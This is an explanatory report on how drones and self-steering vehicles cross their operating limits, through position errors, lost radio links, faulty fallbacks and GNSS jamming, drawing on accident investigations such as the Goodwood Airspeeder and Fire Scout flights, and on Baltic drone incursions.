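# How autonomous vehicles break their operating limits, and how to detect it before harm occurs

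## What does it mean for an autonomous vehicle to break its limits?

On 29 March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 over Durham, in northern England, climbed out of its formation and through the boundary its operator had set, reaching a height of 196 metres. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the area the operator was keeping clear.

Aircraft and cars that steer themselves enter service with operating limits, which are rules on where a vehicle may go or what it may do, such as an airspace boundary, a closed lane or a maximum height. Any crossing of an operating limit is a violation, whether or not it causes harm. *Uvify IFO* (2025), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a violation and records no injury or damage from it.

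Harm can also occur without a violation. In Huntington Woods, Michigan, an Amazon drone caught a fibre-optic cable while taking off after a delivery and crashed onto the garage next door, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The drone was at the address where Amazon had sent it. Unusual flight isn't always a violation either. The AAIB's *Uvify Ifo* (2024) describes a swarm of 638 drones near Bath, some of which twice flew out of formation because of flat batteries in a controller unit. Three drones were left with broken arms, but Aviation Safety Network, quoting the investigators, notes that every drone stayed inside the geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates that software compares with the vehicle's estimated position.

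The operator sets some limits, as at Durham, and the state sets others. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), an EU drone law that Britain kept and amended after leaving the EU, lets the Secretary of State create zones that restrict or exclude drones for safety, security, privacy or environmental reasons. Since January 2026 the British text has also listed "relevant restricted areas", including the zones around protected aerodromes and certain places closed for national security. The official glossary that Dronedesk reproduces calls a violation an "excursion from the operational volume", where the volume is the block of air set aside for the flight.

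### From sensor to motor

A self-steering vehicle repeats a chain of calculations many times a second. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018) describes the chain aboard the German Aerospace Center's research drones, and its outline is typical. It starts with readings from a satellite receiver, a magnetic sensor, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. A program called a navigation filter merges these readings into an estimate of the vehicle's position. Perception software turns data from cameras or distance sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as a map of obstacles.

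The planner then chooses the next path or manoeuvre. On the German drones, a mission manager breaks a task such as exploring an unknown area into waypoints, and a path-planning program finds a route through them. Finally, the flight controller works out the commands for the motors and other moving parts that keep the aircraft on its route despite the wind. A car has much the same chain, ending with the steering and brakes.

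Some operating limits, such as a geofence or a road map, enter this chain as stored data. Others, such as a row of cones across a lane, enter through perception, if the cameras detect them. The planner has to reject paths that cross either kind of limit. A separate program called a runtime monitor can also check the vehicle's behaviour against stated rules during the journey. Adolf and colleagues propose using one to enforce limits on height, speed and location in flight. The function that British law calls "geo-awareness" only detects a potential breach of an airspace limit and alerts the remote pilot, who then has to act.

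These checks can only compare stored or calculated values with each other. They have no access to the vehicle's true position, so a geofence check can be no more accurate than the position estimate it uses.

After a check detects a fault, the vehicle turns to its fallback, such as returning, landing, pulling over or stopping. The fallback helps only if the fault hasn't disabled it too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables both a function and the safeguard against its loss. This happened to a test drone over Salisbury Plain in December 2025. The AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) traces the drone's geofence breach to a faulty module that handled visual navigation and also contained the logic for switching to GPS, so the drone lost visual navigation and its GPS backup together.

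The operational design domain differs from an operating limit, though the two are easy to confuse. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes the domain as "the conditions and limitations under which a system is designed to function". For a drone, that means the weather, speeds and airspace its designers planned for. A drone built for light winds that meets a gale has left its design domain. It may not yet have broken an operating limit, but its designers no longer have grounds to expect it to stay within its limits.

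### How autonomous is autonomous?

UK law defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". An operation is therefore not autonomous if the pilot can intervene, even if they never do. *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, guidance from the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, narrows the category further. If a drone flies home by itself after a lost link (loss of the radio connection to its operator), that does not make the operation autonomous, because the drone is following a pre-programmed emergency procedure.

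After a three-year review, the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommended keeping this dividing line because it leaves no doubt about who is responsible. The Commission accepted that this sets a high bar for autonomy, since a supervisor who oversees several self-flying aircraft and overrides them only in exceptional cases is still their remote pilot. It expects flights without a remote pilot only in the longer term. Some military drones already fly without one. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes attack drones used in July 2026 that had no antenna for communicating with an operator.

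Other definitions are looser. EASA, the European aviation regulator, says on its help page *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?* that fully autonomous drones fly "without the need for any pilot intervention". *Autonomous Operations Basics* quotes the standards body ASTM International, whose definition depends on whether a system makes decisions independently. If a delivery drone flies its whole route without intervention but someone on the ground could redirect it, it would probably count as autonomous under EASA's wording, but it would not under British law.

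A graded scale avoids some of this. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, rates each function of an aircraft from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the human is in control and the machine assists. At level 3 the machine performs the function while a person watches, at level 4 the person may wait for an alert, and at level 5 nobody can intervene in real time. One aircraft can therefore be at level 5 for holding its height and at level 3 for choosing its route. The scale also works better when the link is lost and, for some minutes, nobody can intervene in a flight that the law still treats as remotely piloted. The Law Commission acknowledged in 2024 that the distinction can be difficult to draw in practice for this reason.

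Several of the documented violations involve aircraft that were remotely piloted or only partly automated, so it would be wrong to treat them as failures of machine decision-making. The Durham swarm had a pilot, as did the Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone that flew into Washington's restricted airspace. The 95 kg Alauda Airspeeder that flew away from a demonstration at Goodwood in July 2019 was being flown manually when its remote pilot lost control, and the AAIB (2021) found that it had not been designed, built or tested to any recognisable standard. These cases are still relevant to more autonomous vehicles, which have the same sensors, stored boundaries and fallbacks, but they provide little evidence of how a sophisticated planner behaves.

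### Six places where a limit can be lost

An autonomous vehicle can break a limit because something goes wrong in its position estimate, its perception of the limit, the stored rule or map, the planner's priorities, the control link or flight controller, or the fallback. A hypothetical example helps distinguish these causes. A drone carries medicines from a depot to a clinic, past a hospital with a helipad. Drones must always stay at least 300 metres from the pad, and at least 500 metres away whenever a helicopter is running its engines. The planned route goes around the hospital and stays at least 360 metres from the pad, but one afternoon the drone crosses a limit.

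Its position estimate may be wrong. If satellite signals reflect off a glass tower and shift the estimate 80 metres away from the pad, the software calculates a distance of 360 metres when the true distance is 280. The planner does not correct the course, and the geofence check passes because 360 metres is more than the 300-metre minimum. This is a common-cause failure too, since a single error makes both the steering and the check on it fail. At Durham, the error was vertical. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, corrupted the satellite and height estimates, so the software calculated that the drone was descending and added thrust.

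The drone may also know its position to the metre but miss the limit. When a helicopter on the pad starts its rotors, the outer ring closes, but the camera software may fail to pick out the dark helicopter against a dark roof. The drone then carries on at 360 metres, which was legal a minute earlier. Temporary limits like this are common on roads, and robotaxis have been recalled after driving into closed freeway lanes.

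A vehicle can break its limits without malfunctioning if its stored rule or map is wrong. Suppose the hospital has moved its helipad 150 metres towards the route, but the drone still carries last month's data. It stays 360 metres from the old pad, which is now empty, and passes 210 metres from the new one. Something similar happened at a holiday drone show in Orlando in 2024. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the show began with its flight area shifted 59 feet (18 metres) towards the spectators and that the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off. One drone crossed even that misplaced boundary and struck a seven-year-old boy at about 45 miles an hour, injuring him so badly that he needed open-heart surgery.

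The planner's priorities can lead it to break a limit even when every input is correct. Say a crane blocks the usual route, and the detour around the circle takes 90 seconds longer than a short cut through it. If the planner adds one point for each second of delay and 60 points for entering the circle, the short cut scores 60 and the lawful detour scores 90, so the planner picks the short cut because its score is lower. A designer can prevent this by making the circle a hard constraint, which rules out every path through it, but then has to decide what the drone does when no lawful path exists. The investigations at Durham, Orlando and Salisbury Plain all found the cause in a different part of the chain.

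A vehicle with a sound plan can still break its limits if its commands are corrupted before they reach the motors. In the invented case, radio interference switches the drone into a flight mode that holds height but not horizontal position, and the wind carries it into the circle. The AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) reports similar interference on a training flight in Wales. Ten of the aircraft's twelve control channels suddenly registered values outside the range that the control unit can send, the flight mode changed with no command from the pilot, and motor power fell. The investigators thought a newly fitted transponder (a device that broadcasts an aircraft's position) was the likely source, though they could not confirm it. The aircraft crashed, and its only geofence crossing was a deliberate test, but the same corruption could as easily have sent it across the geofence unintentionally.

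The fallback can itself cause a violation. Suppose the delivery drone loses its radio link after passing the hospital, and it is programmed to respond by flying home in a straight line. That line crosses the helipad that the outward route curved around. More often, the fallback fails to end a violation that has already begun. At Goodwood, the pilot's team operated the kill switch but it had no effect, and the Airspeeder climbed to about 8,000 feet, into controlled airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down. Even a fallback that works may not be enough. The Durham drone's motors did cut out, but it was 196 metres up and landed about 110 metres from the edge of the swarm's flying area.

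A real accident can belong in more than one place on this list. Goodwood belongs under both the control link and the fallback, and Salisbury Plain under both the position estimate and the fallback. The list still helps in judging a safeguard, because a remedy for one place may do nothing at another. For example, a better satellite receiver would not have helped the drone with last month's map.

### What "unpredictable" means

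When people call such behaviour unpredictable, in most of these cases they can only mean that nobody anticipated it, because the computer followed its program. Given the Durham drone's corrupted height readings, the same software would add thrust again, and an engineer with the recorded data could replay the climb. Much learned software is also repeatable, and a trained image classifier with fixed settings will normally make the same mistake on the same picture. Adolf and colleagues observe that systems often fail in flight because unforeseen events invalidate the assumptions behind their requirements, rather than because a programmer made an error. Testing against those requirements would not have revealed the problem.

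A failure cannot always be reproduced, because a calculation may depend on chance or the exact timing of signals. Physical evidence can also burn or break. The operator of the Salisbury Plain drone recovered the wreckage but could not determine whether hardware or software was at fault.

If violations were strictly random, only wider margins would help prevent them. But if they follow from the code in ways nobody anticipated, engineers can find some of them in advance by searching for the conditions that produce them. A runtime monitor may catch others even if nobody foresaw the cause, because it only needs to detect that the vehicle is near a limit.

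### Faults and trespass

All of this concerns vehicles that went where their operators did not intend. A person who knowingly flies a drone over an airport also crosses an operating limit, but the drone is following its pilot's commands, and nothing in the chain from sensor to motor has gone wrong. A careless operator does not intend the violation. The Orlando pilot skipped a step and then chose to continue the show after losing control of 43 drones. That was a serious failing, but the pilot did not mean to put a drone among the spectators.

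An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a vehicle broke its limits because of a fault or because someone meant it to. The UK Airprox Board reviews near misses in British airspace. Its *July 2025 drone summary sheet* (2025) includes a helicopter pilot's report of a drone around the Salisbury Plain training area, where civilian drones may not enter the danger area. The pilot had just heard that all the drones there were clear. Nobody can tell from such a sighting whether someone sent the drone there or lost control of it. The two cases need different remedies. A geo-awareness alert may help a drone pilot who has drifted off course, but one who means to be there can ignore it.

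## What happens when an aircraft loses contact with its operator?

The radio link to an unmanned aircraft carries commands up and readings such as position and battery level down. Losing the link leads to a violation only if the aircraft then flies somewhere it shouldn't. That depends on what its designers and crew programmed before take-off, and on whether that program runs.

### How the software declares a loss

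An aircraft can only infer that its link has failed from the time since the last message arrived, so ground stations send a regular signal called a heartbeat. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a copter running this open-source autopilot program declares the ground station lost after five seconds without a heartbeat by default. The time limit is the same whether someone switched off the ground station's laptop, the copter flew out of range, or a wire came loose. If no ground station ever connected, the check stays inactive whatever the settings.

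While the timer runs, the aircraft keeps doing what it was doing. *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, for the open-source autopilot PX4, recommends a short delay because a manually flown vehicle continues on the pilot's last command until the time is up. A copter moving at 15 metres a second covers 75 metres in five seconds. But if the delay is too short, every brief dropout interrupts the flight. PX4 handles this with a second delay, during which the vehicle holds its position and waits for the link to return before doing anything more drastic. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a similar arrangement for fixed-wing aircraft, which can circle for a while before beginning a longer-term response.

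Missing messages are also an imperfect sign of trouble. On the Velos V3 that crashed in Wales, the control channels registered impossible values instead of going quiet. A timer that only counts missing messages would not detect that as a lost link.

The US Air Force's *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* sets out a complete sequence for the Shadow, a small military aircraft with a parachute. If the link drops, the Shadow waits 15 seconds, then flies straight to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" that the crew entered before launch. It circles there at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its assigned height if that was lower. If an hour passes without contact, it stops its engine and opens the parachute. The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet, which is presumably why the Shadow holds no higher than 2,000 feet.

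In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively found that operators in American airspace agreed a procedure with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each aircraft and mission, so there was no standard one. They simulated three procedures that were in use: turning back after one minute, turning back after eight minutes, and continuing along the planned route. In the simulation, twelve retired air traffic controllers handled a busy Los Angeles approach sector with one drone in it. None of the procedures had a significant effect on safety, traffic flow or workload.

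The experiment had only twelve participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. More importantly, the simulated drone always followed its procedure, and its pilot kept the controller informed. The result is reassuring about predictable aircraft, but the experiment didn't test one that departs from its procedure.

### What each response needs

Circling or hovering requires a working position estimate, spare fuel or battery, and airspace that stays empty, so it is less cautious than it sounds. It also only postpones the problem unless the link comes back.

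Returning to base needs all of that plus a correct home point and a path that crosses no obstacle or operating limit. In the invented medicine drone example, every system worked, but the path home went straight over a helipad. The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) describes an earlier accident in which a DJI Matrice M600 could not return at all. An error in its satellite and compass data put it into manual flight mode, where it did not respond to the pilot's return-to-home command, and it drifted on the wind until it hit the roof of a house. Some aircraft can carry on for a time without satellite signals. After 20 seconds without them, an ArduPilot plane switches to dead reckoning, which means it works out its position from its last known position, speed and heading. Small errors in speed or heading add up, so the aircraft is less certain to follow the intended route on a longer journey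 home.

Continuing the planned route avoids sudden turns, but the route must still be lawful and the aircraft must be able to land at the end of it without help. Landing on the spot requires much less navigation, but there may be a road or a crowd below. Cutting the power requires almost nothing aboard to work except the cut-off, but clear ground is even more important than when landing on the spot.

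PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* states that if several faults occur together and trigger different responses, the vehicle takes the most severe one, for example landing instead of returning.

### The Fire Scout flight of August 2010

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a 3,150-pound (1,430 kg) Fire Scout at its Patuxent River air station in Maryland. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the aircraft was supposed to follow a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, an annex of the station. The Navy lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010).

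The Fire Scout should then have flown back to the airfield and landed. Phelps's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* mentions only a programmed landing, which is probably a shorter description of the same procedure. "That did not happen as planned," a Navy commander told the New York Times, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, the helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 km) north-north-west at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of Washington's restricted airspace. A Navy spokesman told CBS News that the helicopter was about 40 miles from the city.

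Part of the lost-link response worked. The aircraft broadcast the code for lost communications, and the Navy stayed in touch with the FAA, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!*. No other aircraft had to change course. The operators moved to a second ground control station, regained the link and landed the Fire Scout at Webster Field.

FAA figures cited by CBS News put intrusions into this airspace at about two a day, but those aircraft normally have a pilot who can turn round. AVweb's *Fallout From The Runaway DC UAV* reports that Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who was responsible for defending North American airspace, and his commanders considered whether to shoot the drone down or let it run out of fuel. The operators regained control before any F-16s took off.

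The Navy said the aircraft did not return because of a "software anomaly that allowed the aircraft not to follow its preprogrammed flight procedures". This explains why the fallback failed, but not why the link dropped. A second station could reach the aircraft, so its receiver was probably still working and the fault may have been on the ground. *VTUAV (Fire Scout)*, a Pentagon test assessment for the 2009 financial year, had already called the link "not reliable", but did not establish whether the problem was general or limited to the test aircraft.

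Press accounts differ on whether an operator contributed. The Register, drawing on Aviation Week, reported that a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and that the aircraft then abandoned the routine. It did not blame the crew. Neither FlightGlobal nor CBS News mentions such a command. If The Register's account is right, the fault would lie in software that let one late command cancel the routine and did not restart it when contact was lost again. "Operator error" would be the wrong term, because sending commands is the operator's job.

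The accounts also disagree on whether the helicopter turned. FlightGlobal reports that it veered north-west, away from the base, while The Register reports that it continued on course. The helicopter may never have begun its fallback if it held its course, but if it turned, it was carrying out some other instruction.

Sources disagree on how long the helicopter flew without control. CBS News and AVweb both give about 20 minutes, but ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30. The helicopter could have covered the 23 miles in either time, since it would have averaged about 70 miles an hour over 20 minutes or 46 over 30. The 20-minute figure is better sourced because CBS News got it from the Navy's spokesman.

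The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts until early September, restricted how crews could operate them and modified the software. It also said the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Those hours are weak evidence that the fallback works, because it runs only when the link fails. A count of the times a Fire Scout had lost its link and returned would have been more useful.

### The Airspeeder at Goodwood

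The Airspeeder that flew away from Goodwood in July 2019 did carry out its fallback for a lost pilot signal, which was to freeze the throttle at its last setting and use motion sensors to level the aircraft. The Australian company Alauda had built the four-rotor aircraft, which was three metres long and weighed 95 kg, as a three-quarter-scale version of a planned racing craft. It had no satellite receiver, so it could neither return home nor keep to a geofence.

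Alauda preferred this to cutting the power because it gave the pilot time to regain the link. In the safety case it submitted to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to justify the flight, the company stated that an aircraft with no pilot input "will lose altitude gradually and crash land". That was true only after the battery had run down, which could take eight minutes.

About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft was climbing into a left turn when the pilot lost control, and the throttle froze at its climb setting. When the aircraft levelled, it climbed faster, because rotors that had been pushing it partly sideways now pushed straight up. It rose at about 2,000 feet a minute at first. An analyst working for the AAIB estimated from onboard video that the climb lasted 4 minutes 12 seconds and peaked at 7,867 feet, plus or minus 750 feet. Airliners waiting to land at Gatwick circle above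 Goodwood from about 7,000 feet upwards.

When the battery ran down, the Airspeeder fell into a wheat field 875 metres from its take-off point and 40 metres from occupied houses. It hit the ground at about 4,500 feet a minute, with 24,800 joules of energy. European rules for the lowest-risk category of drone forbid deliberate flight over bystanders by any aircraft that can strike with 80 joules. The wind was light that day, and the AAIB saw a significant possibility that a stronger wind would have carried the aircraft over the city of Chichester. The Airspeeder's battery limited how far it could fly, but a 25 kg drone whose operator lost control of it in Latvia in May 2020 had enough fuel for 90 hours. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport, and the drone was found in a tree after 13 days.

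Alauda's only other protection was a kill switch, which used a separate radio frequency. A crew member had to type a command into a laptop, and a transmitter hanging from the laptop's USB cable sent it to the aircraft. A relay (an electrically operated switch) on the aircraft was then meant to stop the motors by cutting power to the flight controller. As soon as the pilot lost control, he alerted the crew member beside him, who tried the kill switch, but the aircraft kept climbing.

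The crew had no warning that the kill switch would fail, because it received signals but sent none back, and a failure did not cut the aircraft's power. Alauda had wired the relay to leave the power on by default so that a failed switch would not bring down a healthy aircraft. The switch passed its test before the flight, but it could have failed at any moment afterwards without anyone noticing. The AAIB considered the opposite wiring safer over an empty display area, since a failed switch would then have brought the aircraft down inside that area.

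The AAIB could not establish why both systems failed, because there was no flight recorder and the crash had damaged the electronics. It thought radio interference or a fault in the onboard controls had probably caused the loss of the link. Alauda's inquiry favoured a frequency conflict. The control link was transmitting at 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power Alauda had used in Australia, on a frequency that British rules did not allow for airborne use. The company had surveyed the control link's signal strength at the site, but not the kill switch's.

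A common-cause failure is also plausible, because the flight controller and the kill switch sat in the same box. Alauda had taken the box from another Airspeeder after a hard landing the day before and refitted it without a detailed inspection. The AAIB thought that reusing these parts may have contributed to the loss of control, but without an inspection it could not tell what condition the circuit boards had been in before take-off.

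### What the approval missed

The CAA had approved the display on 3 July, one day before the accident. A week earlier, its staff had written to Alauda that the aircraft posed a "high safety risk" to the public and seemed to lack critical recovery systems. Because of these concerns, they restricted the flight to a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres a second, with a 45-metre buffer zone between the display area and the spectators' side of the airfield. The viewing platform was 30 metres beyond the buffer.

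These restrictions rested on a simple calculation. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes about two seconds to fall 20 metres, and at 11 metres a second it travels 22 metres forward in that time. If the crew cut the power, the aircraft should therefore come down within the buffer. But the calculation allowed no time for anyone to react. The full sum is:

distance travelled = speed × (reaction time + falling time)

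An aircraft heading for the spectators from the edge of the display area would have stayed within the buffer only if the crew cut the power within 2.1 seconds. After 4.8 seconds, it could have reached the viewing platform. Alauda's procedure took longer than that. The pilot had to repeat "dark" over the radio while spotters checked for people below, then try to regain the signal by moving, before calling "kill". The aircraft also flew at up to 25 metres a second during the display, more than twice the permitted speed. At that speed, it would have travelled 50 metres even if the crew had reacted instantly.

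Reacting quickly would not have helped with a kill switch that did not work, and the CAA had also not tested the assumption that it would work. Alauda rated a radio failure as potentially catastrophic but "improbable", listed the kill switch among the protections against it, and did not consider what would happen if both failed. The CAA did not ask for wiring diagrams or photographs of the control systems, which could have revealed the poor construction. It approved the flight without meeting the company or inspecting the aircraft.

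The safety case also claimed that the finished aircraft had passed the Australian regulator's airworthiness assessment. The CAA contacted the regulator, which said it needed Alauda's permission to release information. The CAA went ahead, relying on what Alauda had told it. The Australian regulator later told the AAIB that it had not specifically assessed the aircraft.

An inspection would also have found that the height and battery monitors described in the safety case were missing, and that the crew had one kill switch instead of the promised one per spotter. Two CAA officials arrived about 50 minutes before the flight, but the crew had already begun their checks and declined to let them observe the briefing.

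The AAIB made 15 recommendations, 13 of them to the CAA. The most direct was to examine any unfamiliar aircraft and watch a test flight before authorising its use. The AAIB also called for radio surveys wherever a safety system depends on a radio link, safety areas that allow for reaction times, a minimum standard for safety systems, and onboard data recorders. It wanted both the CAA and its European counterpart to set design and reliability standards for drones that can strike with more than 80 joules. It argued that restricting where a drone may fly doesn't protect the public if nothing guarantees that the drone will stay there.

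To show that such losses are common, the AAIB cited a CAA survey in which 26% of drone owners had lost a drone. Just over half of the losses involved a flat battery, poor signal or technical failure. Applying these rates to Britain's 106,000 registered operators gives a rough estimate of at least 13,800 uncontrolled landings or crashes, though it doesn't separate lost links from flat batteries.

### Different failures need different tests

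The Fire Scout had a reasonable fallback but did not follow it, while the Airspeeder followed an unsafe one, so the same test would not have caught both problems. PX4's *MC 04 Failsafe Testing* is a checklist in which the crew disconnect the data link in flight and confirm that the drone starts for home after ten seconds. Alauda would have seen the Airspeeder's problem almost at once if it had done this over an empty range with the throttle set for a climb, and a careful reader of the design could have predicted the climb without a flight.

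If the Fire Scout's flaw appeared only when a command arrived just as the fallback was starting, the aircraft might well have passed a test that simply cut the link. To find the flaw, testers would have had to cut the link, restore it for an instant and cut it again, with many different timings. This is faster and safer in software than with a real helicopter, and PX4 provides a simulation of its failsafe logic in which users can try combinations of faults.

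### Aircraft that did not come home

A year before the Fire Scout flight, the US military did bring down one of its own drones. On 13 September 2009, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to down it in a remote area.

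Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives more detail, citing a New York Times report based on leaked Pentagon documents. The armed Reaper was heading for Tajikistan when an F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile. The ground crew then regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into a mountainside.

The Air Force's statement confirms that the crew lost control of the Reaper and that it was heading towards the border, but doesn't mention what they had programmed it to do without a link. The statement therefore doesn't establish that the Reaper was another aircraft that ignored its fallback, though the incident is often described that way, including by The Register.

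There is even less evidence about drones that disappeared. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) describes a Predator that lost its return link in May 2009 and never reached its base. Nobody found the crash site. After another Predator vanished in September 2017, US Air Force investigators blamed a lost link that the crew could not restore "for unknown reasons". The wreckage was still missing when the investigation closed, so there was no way to tell whether the fallback had failed or the aircraft had crashed before the fallback could begin.

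## What happens when a vehicle is wrong about its position?

Even with a perfect radio link, a drone can cross its geofence if its position estimate is wrong, as in the helipad example.

### How a vehicle works out where it is

Outdoors, a vehicle's position estimate usually begins with satellite signals. GPS and similar systems, known together as GNSS, broadcast precise time signals from about 20,000 km up, as WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. It needs at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A clock error of a millionth of a second would change every distance by 300 metres.

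Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Traficom, the Finnish communications regulator, says in *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* that shadowing and reflections are the most common causes of wrong positions on phones and watches. Buildings can cause the same errors in a low-flying drone or a car.

Inertial sensors don't need an outside signal. Software adds up their acceleration readings to get speed, and the speed to get distance, so it adds up the errors as well. A constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If a sensor reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by half a metre after ten seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes.

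Software can use a camera to track how the ground moves between one picture and the next, but this gives only the distance travelled, so small errors accumulate here too. It can also match the view to a stored map or aerial photograph, which gives a position directly and avoids the accumulation. However, this works poorly in fog, in darkness and over open water.

The navigation filter combines these sources in a repeating cycle. It predicts the vehicle's next position, usually from the inertial readings, and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the next satellite or camera reading:

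new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

If the filter predicts that the vehicle is 100 metres east of the depot and the satellite reading is 104 metres, a gain of 0.25 gives a new estimate of 101 metres. The filter uses a higher gain when the readings are precise and a lower one when they are noisy. This smooths out random errors, but readings that are consistently wrong will gradually pull the estimate towards them.

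### The Salisbury Plain accident

The drone that crossed its geofence over Salisbury Plain on 11 December 2025 was a fixed-wing aircraft with four electric motors, built that year. Its operator was using an authorised test area to test a navigation module it had developed. The AAIB based its account on the pilot's report and the operator's own investigation.

Shortly after launch, the ground control station lost command and control of the drone, which flew through its geofence. The crew tried to restore accurate navigation but couldn't. After confirming that the drone was not over a populated area, they terminated the flight. The drone dropped vertically and was damaged beyond economic repair.

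The AAIB does not explain how the crew confirmed where the drone was. They could hardly have relied on its own position estimate, so they presumably located it another way, such as by watching it from the ground.

The bulletin attributes the breach to the loss of command and control in one place and to the navigation module in another, but both explanations may describe the same event. The crew could still terminate the flight, so the radio link was probably working at that point. "Loss of control" may mean that the drone no longer responded properly to navigation commands.

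The operator found a fault in the module that handled visual navigation and also decided when to switch to another source, such as GPS. The failure left the drone "trapped" in a navigation state from which it could not recover. The GPS receiver may have been working throughout, but the drone could not switch to it.

The operator added fallback logic to the flight control system, so that a failed navigation module should no longer prevent the switch. It also changed the pilot's display to give a clear alert when the position data is anomalous. Its safety board required a staged return to flight, and the operator concluded that crews needed clearer briefings on flight termination and better emergency training.

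The first change addresses the common cause directly, but both changes work only if something detects that the position is wrong. Detection is easy if the module stops sending data. If it keeps sending plausible but false positions, the flight control system has to compare them with something else, and the AAIB doesn't describe how the new system does that.

### Jamming and false signals

Someone outside the vehicle can also disrupt its position estimate. WTOP News describes two kinds of interference. Jamming overwhelms the receiver with a strong signal in the satellites' frequency range, so it cannot work out a position. Spoofing imitates the satellites' signals, so the receiver works out a false position.

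Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing because the satellite readings stop, whereas spoofed readings keep arriving and may look normal. During jamming, the drone can continue on its inertial sensors, but its position error grows, and the wind may push it sideways without the software measuring the full effect.

The best-supported recent cases are four Ukrainian military drones that came down in Finland in March and April 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, Finnish police and border guards concluded in September that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course. All four carried explosives, but the authorities reported no injuries or damage.

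Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său* reports that investigators examined the drones, analysed monitoring data and exchanged information with other countries, including Ukraine. Separately, the regulator Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) reports that interference increased that spring.

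The kind of interference is not entirely certain. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) uses the word *häirintä*, which can cover interference in general, so it does not rule out false signals. Even so, a finding of interference plus weather describes drones that lost their way, and it isn't evidence that anyone steered them into Finland.

The causes are less certain in Estonia. On 25 March 2026, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station and exploded. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) quotes the head of Estonia's security service, who confirmed within days that the drone was Ukrainian. But prosecutors closed their investigation in October without establishing where the drone came from or exactly what had happened, because too little of it had survived. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in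 Auvere drone incident* (2026) adds that prosecutors found no grounds to call the incident a deliberate attack on Estonia.

By December 2026, Estonia had counted 39 drones entering its airspace on 12 days that year, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). Six came down on Estonian territory, including one that a fighter jet destroyed. The defence minister, Martin Herem, said possible causes included a human or technical error in a drone's settings, electronic interference, and physical damage from Russian air defences. He said nobody could explain why one drone had crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia on 11 November.

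Ukraine's foreign ministry said in May that Russia "continues to redirect Ukrainian drones into the Baltics", according to Japan Today's *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia*. Lithuania's foreign minister also called the redirection deliberate. Ukraine's foreign minister said an investigation had proved this for drones that entered Latvia, according to UNIAN's *Сибига раскрыл причину инцидента с украинскими дронами в Латвии*.

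These claims may be true, but the public evidence doesn't establish them. In March, Military Times reported that it was unclear whether Russia was redirecting drones or whether they were straying because of interference meant to protect Russian sites. Estonia's military said there was heavy jamming and spoofing when the jet shot down the drone on 19 May. Interference is therefore a likely cause, but that doesn't show where Russia wanted the drone to go.

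An accident is also plausible because the flights were so long. Some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory, and Auvere is less than 50 km from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Over 1,000 km, a heading error of less than three degrees would put a drone 50 km off course. Investigators would need the drone's navigation records or recordings of the false signals to tell deliberate steering from accidental drift.

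There is less evidence for 2025. Military Times mentions Ukrainian drone fragments found near Elva, Estonia, that August after a night of strikes on Russia, but it doesn't give a cause. The interference in 2026 isn't enough reason to assume that interference was also the cause in 2025.

### Testing whether a reading is believable

The standard way to catch a bad position reading is to measure how far it is from the filter's prediction, compared with how far apart the two normally are:

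d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

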